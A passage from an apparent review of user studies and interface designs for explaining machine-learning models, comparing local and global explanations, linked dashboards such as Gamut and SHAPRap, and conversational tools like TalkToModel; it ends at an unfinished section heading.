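### From a few loans to a general rule

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how a crossbow or the tides work until they have to explain it, and then they rate their understanding lower. The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capitals. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together.

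In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) suspected that Shapley values encourage the same mistake, because they give each feature a simple number that hides interactions. For example, the earlier models f = x₁ · x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 had the same attributions for the case (1, 1), although only f contains an interaction.

In the experiment, participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, including credit history and number of dependents. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32 percent and blue cells marked values that lowered it. They could load 16 different requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction, but they saw no global explanation.

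Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A rating of 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant also knowing the effect of each value and any interactions.

| Stage | Average rating, with moderator | Average rating, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not measured | 4.33 |
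| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63 percent of the moderated participants and 72 percent of the crowd workers lowered their rating. The moderated participants lost confidence as soon as they had to write an account of the model, on which they spent about 11 minutes. The crowd workers spent about 7 minutes on theirs, and their confidence hardly changed, even after they took the test, until they saw how many answers they had got wrong.

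The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose the predicted risk of a new borrower from five ranges, and in the other two they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would produce about 1.9 right answers. The moderated participants averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, so both groups had learned a little about the model.

This is good evidence that people overrate what they learn from local explanations, but weaker evidence that the explanations cause the overrating. The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and the Shapley values added only 0.42. The test also required more understanding than a rating of 4 implies, since someone can know that credit history matters most without being able to estimate a borrower's risk to within 20 percentage points, so part of the fall in ratings may be a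 reaction to a hard test. Because no group saw a global explanation, we can't tell from the study whether one would have helped.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which showed how they built their general rules. They looked down each column for colours that stayed the same. One sorted the table, quickly loaded new samples and concluded that credit history worked "without dependencies" on other features, but a later sample contradicted this. Most focused on odd cases. They copied such a case into the simulator and changed one value at a time, or compared two similar borrowers.

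These methods are sensible, and all six people realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged by how much. To remember what they had seen, they made up short rules, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and overlooked other features that mattered, such as gender. Some assumed that a feature always raises or always lowers the prediction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Some struggled to tell when an odd case justified a general conclusion. They wanted to see groups of similar borrowers for whom the features had consistent effects, which a regional explanation provides.

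### Reading more than the explanation shows

People also misread global explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether readers notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple and the explanations were exact, so any mistakes came from how people read the explanations.

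For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave them enough information to judge and one that it didn't. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, an importance ranking shows whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because it shows how much a feature matters but not in which direction.

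| Explanation | Scope | Right about what it showed | Right about what it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot of two features for one person | local | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance ranking | global | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | local | 53% | 39% |
| The model's full formula or tree | global | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the paper's regression coefficients. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so for three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at recognising missing information. Most gave a definite answer when there wasn't one. Some may have avoided "cannot infer" because choosing it can feel like giving up. But the people who got these questions wrong were more confident than those who got them right.

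In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people read too much into all four explanations, including the global ones. This finding is better supported than the paper's conclusion that easy-to-understand explanations are also more misleading, which the data support only weakly. Counterfactuals did better than the other three on missing information, but the ranking and the plot weren't significantly worse than the full model. People who understood the stated information well were also no worse at spotting the gaps than people who understood it poorly.

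Expertise helps only partly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each had local and global charts from either SHAP or an additive model. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age.

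Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong with age. Another saw the jump on the chart and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had built into the task.

The data scientists were more careful about generalising from single cases. When asked to suggest improvements to the model using local explanations of 20 people it had misclassified, 8 of the 11 recognised that they couldn't do this effectively. Lack of training may therefore explain some of the mistakes in the lending study, although the data scientists' question also drew attention to the small number of cases.

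Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again with both kinds of chart. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the scores on the local chart meant, and 1.9 percent could do so for the global chart. Including partly correct descriptions raises the figures to 22 and 4 percent. About half didn't understand the scores on either chart at all.

For about half the sample, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. About two thirds of all participants considered the model ready to deploy. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy it.

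Having both kinds of explanation clearly didn't guarantee understanding. The survey doesn't show whether the charts made people's judgement worse, because everyone saw some.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps helped people learn about some of the image features a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. They recommend that researchers look beyond explanations of single cases.

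Researchers also generalise from heatmaps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had based on heatmaps of game-playing agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. In 87 percent of the claims, the researchers used the heatmaps to propose what the agent had learned. They provided additional or more direct experimental evidence for only three claims.

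These generalisations are sometimes right. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) showed non-experts a video of an agent that played Breakout by relying on hint pixels on the screen. At first, 67.7 percent thought it mainly used the ball. After they watched the same video with heatmaps, 67.7 percent correctly said it used the hint pixels. The heatmaps gave them many local explanations in a row, and these mostly pointed to the same place. The lending model had no such simple pattern, so a few cases were a much worse guide to the rest.

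### Giving people both kinds

Testing whether both kinds of explanation are better than one requires comparing people who have only local explanations, only global explanations, or both. The zebra study by Schrouff and colleagues had no group with only local explanations. Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, included all three groups in two experiments with 30 computer science researchers each.

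Their system recommends research papers. The local explanation lists two to four terms that led it to recommend a particular paper, and the global explanation lists the 80 terms most related to the user's whole feed. In the first experiment, participants had up to 15 minutes to improve a feed on a topic of their own. Half of them used the two kinds of explanation separately, in random order, and the other half used them together.

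People given both kinds of explanation agreed more strongly than people given only one that they could explain how they would like the system to behave when the feed was not completely relevant (p = 0.015 against the global explanation alone and p = 0.030 against the local one alone). But the experiment included more than 20 comparisons of ratings, so about one should fall below 0.05 by chance, and neither difference was significant after correcting for this. These were also participants' ratings of their own ability, and nobody checked whether their suggestions would have worked.

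The second experiment tested understanding more directly, using feeds that the researchers had prepared. Participants judged which of six recommended papers were relevant and how the system would rank three others. Those with both kinds of explanation did no better on either task. They also didn't feel better able to explain how to improve the system, as their counterparts in the first experiment had. The researchers asked participants to advise a software developer on improving the recommendations, which could have checked that earlier result, but participants misunderstood the question and the researchers discarded it.

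People did differ in how long they took. Of the relevant papers, the prepared feed on misinformation in social media recommended only those about coronavirus. The global list made this easy to notice because it included terms such as "covid". People with only local explanations had to compare several papers to notice it, and people with both had more to read.

On this feed, participants with both kinds of explanation took longer to identify irrelevant papers than participants with either kind alone. They also took longer than participants with only global explanations to identify the relevant paper the system had underrated. These results come from only 22 people, in groups of seven or eight, and did not appear on the other prepared feed. In a follow-up study with time limits, no kind of explanation clearly helped people find more errors. The evidence that having both kinds slows people down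 is therefore no stronger than the evidence that it helps them.

In the first experiment, nine of the 30 participants said they forgot about the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said this about the global explanation. This may be partly because each local explanation was behind a button. Participants who had the global list also wanted the local explanations to be less varied. The system deliberately varied the local terms to give users more terms to adjust, but this was less useful to people who could adjust the global list instead.

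Another test, reported in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), used the game Pac-Man. The researchers showed people short video summaries of how different agents played. Some summaries gave a global explanation by showing decisive moments, when the choice of action mattered most. Others showed moments sampled without regard to their importance. Each type was shown with or without heatmaps, which were the local explanation, making four groups.

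Showing people the decisive moments clearly improved their understanding of the agents. Adding heatmaps mostly made no significant difference, although some evidence suggested that they helped people see what information an agent used. Radensky and colleagues cite this study as showing that people did best with both kinds of explanation, but most of the benefit came from the global one.

The local explanation may have failed because it was a heatmap. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the local explanation instead showed how much each part of an agent's reward had influenced a decision. In two user studies, participants had to work out the agents' priorities. Both kinds of explanation had significant benefits, but the local one was generally more useful. The global explanations, which were video summaries, helped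 further when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

Which kind of explanation helps more therefore seems to depend on the method and the question. People can read an agent's priorities almost directly from a breakdown of its rewards, but they have to infer them from a heatmap.

These studies also show that local explanations are difficult to test on their own. A researcher has to choose which cases to show, and that choice gives people some information about the agent's general behaviour. Even the sampled summaries showed several moments of play. A developer who builds a screen of "only local" explanations has to make the same choice.

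### Judging whether a prediction is fair

*Explaining Models*, by Dodge and colleagues, shows what each kind of explanation can reveal, although no participant saw both. In 2018, 160 crowd workers judged a model's predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The model used race as one of its features. Each worker saw one style of explanation for six defendants and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7.

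Two styles were global. One showed how heavily the model weighted each feature, and the other gave the share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome. Of the two local styles, one showed which changes would reverse the prediction, and the other showed how many similar defendants had the predicted outcome.

For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the prediction. Workers rated these predictions less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with local explanations because these could state that the model would have predicted no reoffending if the defendant had been white. With the global explanations, workers had to work out that the defendant was close enough to the dividing line for race to decide the result.

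The statistical support is mixed. Of the reported comparisons between a local and a global style, only reversing changes versus feature weights was significant at the usual level (p = 0.02). Three others had p-values of about 0.07 or were not reported as significant.

People's existing opinions also affected their ratings. A third of the workers considered race a fair or neutral feature to use, and learning that it had determined a prediction didn't make them rate that prediction as less fair. People who already trusted machine learning gave higher fairness ratings when they saw global explanations. Using such ratings to check a model is therefore risky, because an explanation can reassure people without showing them that the model is fair.

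The experiment supports the idea that local and global explanations answer different questions. It doesn't show that someone with both would judge fairness better, since a reviewer might find the global explanation reassuring and ignore the local one.

### Text written by AI

A newer approach is to have a language model explain the charts. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people. The participants saw charts for seven situations, such as credit risk and bike rental. Four charts were local and three were global. Each person saw every chart once by itself and once with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

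The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96. The gain was 0.36 points for local charts and 0.32 for global ones, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.80). The text could still help more with one kind than the other. Going by the published figures, the data are roughly consistent with anything from a 0.15-point advantage for global charts to a 0.19-point advantage for local ones, and the larger of these is about half the whole effect. Each situation also had only one chart, so a difference between local and global could come from the topic or the chart's design.

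The rating question is about the whole model, but a local chart shows only one prediction. Participants rated a chart of one patient's risk of death 3.90 on average, slightly higher than the 3.88 for a global ranking for credit risk. The text made them even more confident. If the illusion of explanatory depth also applies here, a clearer account of one prediction could strengthen the mistaken belief that it explains the whole model.

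The study can't settle this, because it didn't test what people had learned. The text also raised trust in the predictions by 0.26 points, and some of it gave reasons for trust unrelated to the chart. For example, the text for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent.

Nearly 60 percent of the participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprising for a study of ordinary users and may mean that some misunderstood the question. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, although their results were similar to those of the full sample.

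### Comparing felt and tested understanding

| Study | Task | Participants | Explanations | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromik and colleagues | learn how a model rates loans | 40 moderated, 107 crowd workers | local | felt and tested | felt understanding fell by 0.87 and 1.11 points out of 7; 2.85 and 2.66 of 8 answers right |
| Xuan and colleagues | judge statements about disease models | 200 lay people | two local, two global, one at a time | tested | people often missed what an explanation left out |
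| Kaur and colleagues, survey | examine an income model | 197 data scientists | both | felt and tested | 5.6% could describe the local scores, 1.9% the global ones |
| Radensky and colleagues, first experiment | improve a feed of papers | 30 researchers | local, global or both | felt | both seemed better on one question, but not after correction |
| Radensky and colleagues, second experiment | find errors in a feed | 30 researchers | local, global or both | felt and tested | no significant difference in scores or ratings |
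| Huber and colleagues | understand Pac-Man agents | four groups | video summaries with or without heatmaps | tested | decisive moments helped; heatmaps mostly didn't |
| *Explaining Models* | judge predictions of reoffending | 160 crowd workers | one of two local or two global styles | fairness rating | local styles better exposed predictions that depended on race |
| Truss and colleagues | rate seven charts | 128 online participants | local and global, with and without AI text | felt | similar gains for local and global charts |

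The clearest suggestion that people benefit from having both local and global explanations comes from the first experiment with the paper recommender, which measured how much people felt they understood. The same researchers found no such benefit when they tested people's accuracy. Among the studies that tested understanding, those with game-playing agents found some benefit from each kind of explanation, but it depended on the explanation method.

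Finding no difference between the kinds of explanation doesn't show that they are equally good, especially in a small study. With 15 people in each of two groups, a difference must be about one standard deviation for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and that is a very large effect for a change in explanation. The recommender experiments could easily have missed a moderate but useful benefit.

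Newer studies can also be small. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, divided 15 people among four conditions, about four in each, and relied on their ratings of trust and explanation quality.

The stakes were low in all of these studies. The lenders had no money at risk, the crowd workers' fairness ratings affected no defendant, and a researcher who gets a poor recommendation can skip it. Radensky and colleagues point out that people can often judge a paper from its title without any explanation, so either kind could add little. A loan officer or doctor who has to answer for a decision might study the explanations more carefully.

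More effort might not be enough, though. In the lending study, the moderated participants spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations as the crowd workers did, yet averaged only 0.19 more correct answers. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected the scores. The moderated participants became more cautious when they had to write down how the model worked, which suggests time helps more if people use it to check their understanding.

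Most of these studies also left people to connect the local and global information themselves. Interactive displays such as Gamut and SHAPRap, and conversational tools such as Explanation Navigator, are designed to help people make that connection. A poor result with separate charts therefore doesn't mean that people would do poorly when the two kinds of explanation are better connected.

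## Screens that link single cases to the whole model

A screen can show a chart of one prediction next to a chart of the whole model and still leave people to work out how the two fit together. Linked charts do more of this work, because choosing something in one chart changes the other. A screen fully integrates local and global explanations if it meets three conditions:

- choosing a case marks its position in the global chart;
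- choosing a region of the global chart lists the cases in it;
- both charts measure the same quantity, so a reader can find a case's number in either.

Suppose a global chart for the loan formula plots the attribution to missed payments, which is +5 for a clean record and −15 for a missed payment. Selecting the applicant who scored 40 puts a dot at −15. Selecting −15 lists the quarter of applicants who have missed a payment. An importance ranking can't be linked this way. Its bar for missed payments shows the average size of the attribution over all applicants, 7.5, so no single applicant has a position on it.

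Links can also reveal interactions. The models f = x₁ · x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 have the same importance chart and the same explanation of the case (1, 1), so viewing those two charts side by side doesn't help anyone tell the models apart. A linked global chart can help if it plots each case's attribution to x₁ against its value of x₁ and lists the cases behind the dots a user selects. If the user selects the dots where x₁ is 1 and the attribution is ½, the list for g contains cases with both values of x₂, while the list for f contains only cases where x₂ is also 1, which shows that the effect of x₁ in f depends on x₂.

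### Marking a case on the model's curves

*Interacting with predictions* (2016) introduced Prospector, an early tool of this kind. Prospector turns partial dependence plots into a row of coloured bars, one for each feature, where the colour shows the predicted risk at each value (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016, *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*). A round label on each bar marks the selected patient's value. The user can drag the label and watch that patient's prediction change.

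In one model, the predicted risk rose with blood glucose but dipped sharply at the average value. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients had exactly that value, because someone had filled in missing measurements with the average. This global view helps users interpret a single prediction, since a patient whose label sits in the dip may have a low predicted risk only because nobody measured their glucose.

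Partial dependence is an average over patients, so a bar's colours may not show how the prediction would change for the selected patient. For f, the bar for x₁ would be a single colour, but dragging its label from 1 to −1 in the case (1, 1) would change the prediction from 1 to −1.

Google's What-If Tool (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) shows a map of all the cases on one side of the screen and an editor for the selected case on the other. It plots how the prediction for that case changes with each feature, and can also plot the average curve for the whole dataset.

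The main example is a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. It gave one person with a capital gain of $3,411 a score of 0.336. Raising the gain to $20,000 raised the score to 0.991, which seems natural. But the most similar person whom the network classified as a high earner had no capital gain. The curve for capital gains showed that the network had learned to treat small gains, but not zero gains, as a sign of low income, which explains the apparent contradiction.

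The tool also helped a researcher find a bug in a model that a technology company was already using. The researcher loaded 2,000 cases and noticed that the curve for one feature was flat in every case they looked at. The bug had prevented the model from receiving that feature. A flat average curve would have been weaker evidence, because opposite effects in different cases can cancel out in an average.

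### Gamut

*Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) connects local and global explanations more closely, but only for additive models, where each feature has its own curve and a prediction is the sum of the curves' heights. To design the tool, the team surveyed earlier research and interviewed four senior machine learning researchers and five practitioners. They identified six capabilities that an explanation tool should have and illustrated them with a model of house prices.

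| Capability | Example question | What Gamut provides |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one prediction | What contributed to this house's price of $250,000? | a chart of each feature's contribution |
| Compare predictions | What distinguishes five houses in a neighbourhood and their prices? | a second chart for another house |
| Test changes | How would an extra bedroom change the price? | a new prediction when the user points at a curve |
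| Find similar cases | Which other houses have similar features or prices? | a table column with each house's distance from the selected one |
| Find regions of error | Is a $400,000 prediction for a new house reliable if most of the data are older, cheaper houses? | a histogram of the data under each curve |
| Rank features | Does it make sense that floor area, year built and location matter most? | a list of features sorted by importance |

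The histogram supports the fifth capability only indirectly. It shows where the data are thin, but a model can also make large errors where data are plentiful. The table helps by listing the difference between each house's actual and predicted price.

Gamut has three linked views. The first shows the model's curves, the second breaks down the selected house's predicted price in a waterfall chart, and the third is a table of all the houses. The waterfall chart starts at the average prediction and adds one feature's contribution at a time until it reaches the predicted price. When the user selects a house, an amber dot appears on each feature's curve at that house's value, and the dot's height equals that feature's step in the waterfall chart. Pointing at another house in the table adds a second waterfall chart and a set of grey dots.

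In the paper's example, the model predicts $190,606 for one house and $188,620 for another. The first house has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295 to its predicted price, while the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Quality therefore puts the first house $36,635 ahead, but the predictions differ by only $1,986, so the other features must favour the second house by $34,649. Someone who saw only the two prices might miss the difference in quality. The two dots on the quality curve show it, and the rest of the curve shows what other ratings would be worth.

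Going from the curve back to the houses takes more effort. For example, a user can filter the table's quality column to list the houses rated 9 or 10.

Hohman and colleagues tested Gamut with 12 data scientists at Microsoft, half of whom had only a year's experience of machine learning. Each participant explored two models in a 90-minute session and answered about ten prepared questions on each. All 12 answered the questions successfully and used both local and global explanations. Novices tended to use local explanations, more experienced participants used global ones more often, and the most expert moved easily between the two.

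One participant noticed in a waterfall chart that many small contributions added up to a substantial part of the prediction. This local explanation corrected the common assumption that it is enough to consider a model's top few features.

Everyone used both kinds of explanation, which isn't surprising because the researchers had written the questions to exercise all of Gamut's capabilities. The differences between novices and experts are more informative, though they come from observing only 12 people. The study also had no group with unlinked charts, so it can't show how much the links helped.

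Some participants at first mistook a waterfall chart of one house for a description of the whole model, but the researchers judged that by the end everyone understood how the views fitted together. Participants were also quick to find reasons for what they saw without asking whether the explanation was correct, and linking the charts does nothing to prevent this.

### SHAPRap

When features interact, a single curve can't show a feature's exact contribution in each case. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* presents SHAPRap, a tool designed for people without technical training that shows how much these contributions vary. It explains a model of loan defaults made of 100 boosted decision trees.

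One part of the screen is a table of loan requests, where red cells mark values that raise the predicted risk and green cells mark values that lower it. The other part has a box plot for each feature value, such as "self-employed". The box covers the middle half of that value's past attributions. A narrow box means the value affects most borrowers similarly, and a wide one means its effect depends on their other features.

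When an attribution is very unusual (more than one and a half box lengths beyond the box), SHAPRap shows an orange warning in both parts of the screen not to generalise from this case. Pointing at the warning highlights the borrower's other unusual attributions, which may belong to the features that interact.

The box plots would distinguish f from g. When x₁ is 1, its attribution under g is always ½, so the box shrinks to a line. Under f, half of the attributions are ½ and half are −½, so the box stretches from one to the other. But no attribution lies outside the box, so no warning appears. The warnings can catch rare interactions but miss one that affects everybody, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that a feature always works the same way.

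Sixteen people explored SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes and then used the box plots to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Six of the 16 did worse than random guessing would on average. Eleven had said they understood at least which features mattered most, but five of those 11 failed to beat random guessing. Chromik and colleagues found a similar gap between how well people thought they understood a model and how well they did when tested in their lending study, where people saw only local explanations.

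The quiz favoured SHAPRap in one respect, because each loan request had at most two unusual attributions. But only six participants already knew how to read a box plot. One participant understood what the boxes meant but struggled to apply them to the borrowers, and thought it might just take practice. Some liked the short texts that appeared when they pointed at part of the screen, and one wanted a summary of each loan request and of the model overall. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the box plots helped or hindered the people who did badly.

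### In sequence, together or linked

DashAI is a program for training models without writing code. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether people prefer to see explanations one after another or all at once. Half of their 20 participants generated and interpreted a permutation importance chart, then a partial dependence plot, and finally a SHAP explanation of one prediction. The other half generated all three and interpreted them together. Each group had five novices and five experts.

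Satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.38), but with ten people in each group, the test could have missed even a large difference. The study also compared only the timing of the charts, which weren't linked in either condition.

The reported success rates were 100 percent for the importance chart, 90 percent for the partial dependence plot, 80 percent for the SHAP explanation and 90 percent for all three together. These are presented as results for 20 people, but according to the paper's appendix, one group did the separate tasks and the other did the combined task, so each figure probably describes ten people. To succeed, a participant had to display an explanation and interpret it aloud, but the interpretation didn't have to be correct.

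Better evidence about links comes from a study of a different kind of explanation, texts in which an AI model explains its answers to questions about pictures (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026, *ExCritique*). Each text has automatic scores, for example for whether the picture supports its claims. In ExCritique, choosing a range of scores filters a map of all the examples, and choosing an example opens the picture, the text and the evidence behind its scores. The researchers compared ExCritique with a spreadsheet that contained the same information and could be sorted but not filtered.

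Sixteen researchers and practitioners used the linked screen and the spreadsheet for ten minutes each. They found an average of 2.44 possible problems with the linked screen and 1.69 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.04), although they didn't open significantly more examples. One participant found unusual combinations of scores "with two clicks" on the linked screen, while the spreadsheet required tedious scrolling. The linked screen was no easier to use, with a usability score of 70 out of 100 compared with 73 for the spreadsheet.

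The data are consistent with a benefit of anywhere from almost no extra problems to about one and a half. Nobody checked whether the problems were real, and a spreadsheet with good filters might have worked as well. Still, unlike the studies of Gamut and SHAPRap, this experiment gave people the same information in both conditions and changed how they could move through it.

### What current dashboards leave apart

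*A Human-Centered Multiperspective and Interactive Visual Tool For Explainable Machine Learning* (Lopes, Soares and colleagues, 2025) compares its own tool with 23 earlier approaches, only eight of which have both local and global visualisations. The list is incomplete, since it omits Gamut and the What-If Tool, and it doesn't record whether the local and global visualisations are linked.

Dashboards often put global and local explanations in separate tabs. The open-source Explainer Dashboard, which *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) uses for comparison, has tabs for overall feature importance and single predictions, and sliders for testing changes. *XplainAct* (2025) goes further by connecting a map, an explanation view and a view of subgroups. Its global chart has a dot for every case, so a selected case could appear there.

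Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard mainly links its views through groups of cases. *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* explains that a user can define a group, such as people under 64, and apply it to most of the dashboard. The user can also save the cases in one branch of a tree that shows where the model makes errors as a new group. But the dashboard shows overall feature importance in one pane and feature importance for single cases in another. The user can compare up to five cases in the single-case pane, but the instructions don't mention any way to mark them on the global chart.

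| Tool | Global view | From a case to the model | From the model to cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | map of cases, average curves | highlights the case on the map | sort cases into groups on the map |
| Gamut | one curve per feature | puts a dot on every curve | filter the table |
| SHAPRap | box plots of past attributions | marks very unusual values | sort the table by a feature |
| Responsible AI dashboard | importance charts | separate panes | save a group of cases |

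The What-If Tool is still available on PyPI, an index of Python software, as is the Learning Interpretability Tool, which is used to examine a model's behaviour across many cases. Wexler and colleagues had hoped the What-If Tool would also reach journalists and activists, but using it required a trained model and a dataset, so most users had technical backgrounds. A refused loan applicant has neither a model nor a dataset, and would depend on the lender to provide a screen linking their case to the whole model.

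### Design choices

Designers have to decide which explanation people see first. The dashboard that *TalkToModel* (2022) uses for comparison opens on the global importance chart. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) describes a computer game that offers hints when a player's face suggests they need help. The game begins with a five-minute video about how the system works in general, and players can then press a button at any time to see why the system made a particular prediction.

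Starting with the global view suits a developer who is looking for faults and doesn't yet know which cases matter. A loan officer who opens an applicant's file already has a case, and would probably do better to start with it and then compare it with others. The novices in Gamut preferred local explanations, which weakly supports starting with the case, and DashAI's results don't favour either order.

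Designers also have to decide what to hide until someone asks for it. When Radensky and colleagues showed early designs of their paper recommender to six researchers, most wanted to switch each kind of explanation on and off, and to see them combined when both were on. The finished design kept the global list in a sidebar and put each local explanation behind a button, which may be why some participants forgot about the local ones. SHAPRap hides only the supporting text and keeps both charts in view, but its users found the screen overwhelming at first. A compromise would be to keep a small mark for the selected case on the global chart and let people open the details from there.

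The screen also needs to show clearly which cases each chart covers, since even data scientists mistook a chart of one house for a chart of the model. Titles such as "this applicant" and "all 614 past applicants" would help more than the words "local" and "global". Microsoft's dashboard always shows the name of the current group in the top left corner. But its analysis of causes covers the whole dataset whichever group is selected, so someone who has selected women under 30 could see that group's name above results for everyone.

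SHAPRap's box plots compare each case with the data used to build and check the model, but Chromik suggests they could instead use the predictions a particular user has already seen. This would match the user's experience, but a loan officer who handles only unusual applications would get a misleading idea of what is normal.

Linking a single case to the whole model is harder when the model isn't additive, because the dot for that case may not lie on the average curve. Designers can show the spread of contributions, as SHAPRap does, or draw the case's own curve alongside the average, as the What-If Tool can. Additive models are also harder to display if they include surfaces for pairs of features. Hohman and colleagues call this an open design challenge.

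They also suggest training an additive model to imitate a more complex one and exploring the imitation. Every link would then be exact only for the imitation. The best additive imitation of f, for example, is zero everywhere, so its curves would be flat and every dot would sit at zero, while f predicts 1 or −1. A tool that uses an imitation should therefore show how far the imitation's prediction for each case differs from the original model's. Gamut's table already has a column for the difference between predicted and actual prices, and a similar column could show this gap.

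## Tools that answer questions in conversation

Users of linked charts still have to decide which chart to look at. With a conversational tool, the user asks a question in ordinary words and the software chooses the explanation. But the same question can call for a local, regional or global explanation. Suppose someone asks how much missed payments matter in the lender's model. The answer could be +5 for the applicant who scored 60, −15 for people with a missed payment on file, or an average size of 7.5 over all applicants. All three are correct, but the person probably wanted only one of them.

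These tools typically work in four steps:

1. Interpret the question, including which cases it covers and whether the user wants, for example, a ranking or the effect of a change.
2. Select a suitable method, such as SHAP for one applicant's score or a partial dependence plot for a general trend.
3. Run the method on the model.
4. Put the result into words, often with a chart.

Language models are good at interpreting questions and writing replies, but the numbers in those replies should come from the explanation method. A language model that hasn't run the lender's model can only guess at them. If it gave the attribution to a missed payment as −12, the applicant couldn't tell that the true value was −15, because both look reasonable. When the number comes from SHAP, a developer can check it by repeating the calculation.

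### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. A language model translates each question into a short command. For example, a question about the three most important features for people over 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The filter sets the scope, which can be one person, a group or the whole dataset. The rest of the command selects an operation, such as ranking features, finding counterfactuals or summarising the model's errors.

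The software prevents the language model from producing commands outside this vocabulary. It also writes replies by inserting results into fixed templates, because freely generated text might contain invented information.

In a sample conversation about diabetes, the user asks about patients over 30. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2 percent of them, or 69.9 percent if everyone's body mass index rises by 10. The user then asks how important body mass index is in this group and where the model makes mistakes. The software keeps the age filter, so the user gets several regional explanations without defining the group again. The replies also include group sizes, which help the user interpret the error rates. The model is wrong about 62.3 percent of one subgroup and 100 percent of another, but the second contains only two patients.

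If the user doesn't ask for a particular method, TalkToModel compares several. It runs LIME with four neighbourhood sizes and a version of SHAP, slightly changes the features that each ranks highest, and keeps the explanation whose top features affect the prediction most. This saves the user a technical decision. But if TalkToModel picks LIME for one patient and SHAP for another, their numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two methods measure different things.

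Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with the Explainer Dashboard. Their participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes model with each tool.

| Participants | Tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
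| Healthcare workers | dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Trained in machine learning | dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Trained in machine learning | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

TalkToModel was also faster, with a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 for the dashboard. These large differences show that people could find information more easily, but not that they understood the model better. The researchers supplied the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49, and a user could type them into TalkToModel almost unchanged. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for one prediction. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. A better-organised dashboard might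 have narrowed the gap.

Despite their scores, only 7 of the 13 trained participants said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, and one preferred to examine the data personally.

### Asking questions of a global explanation

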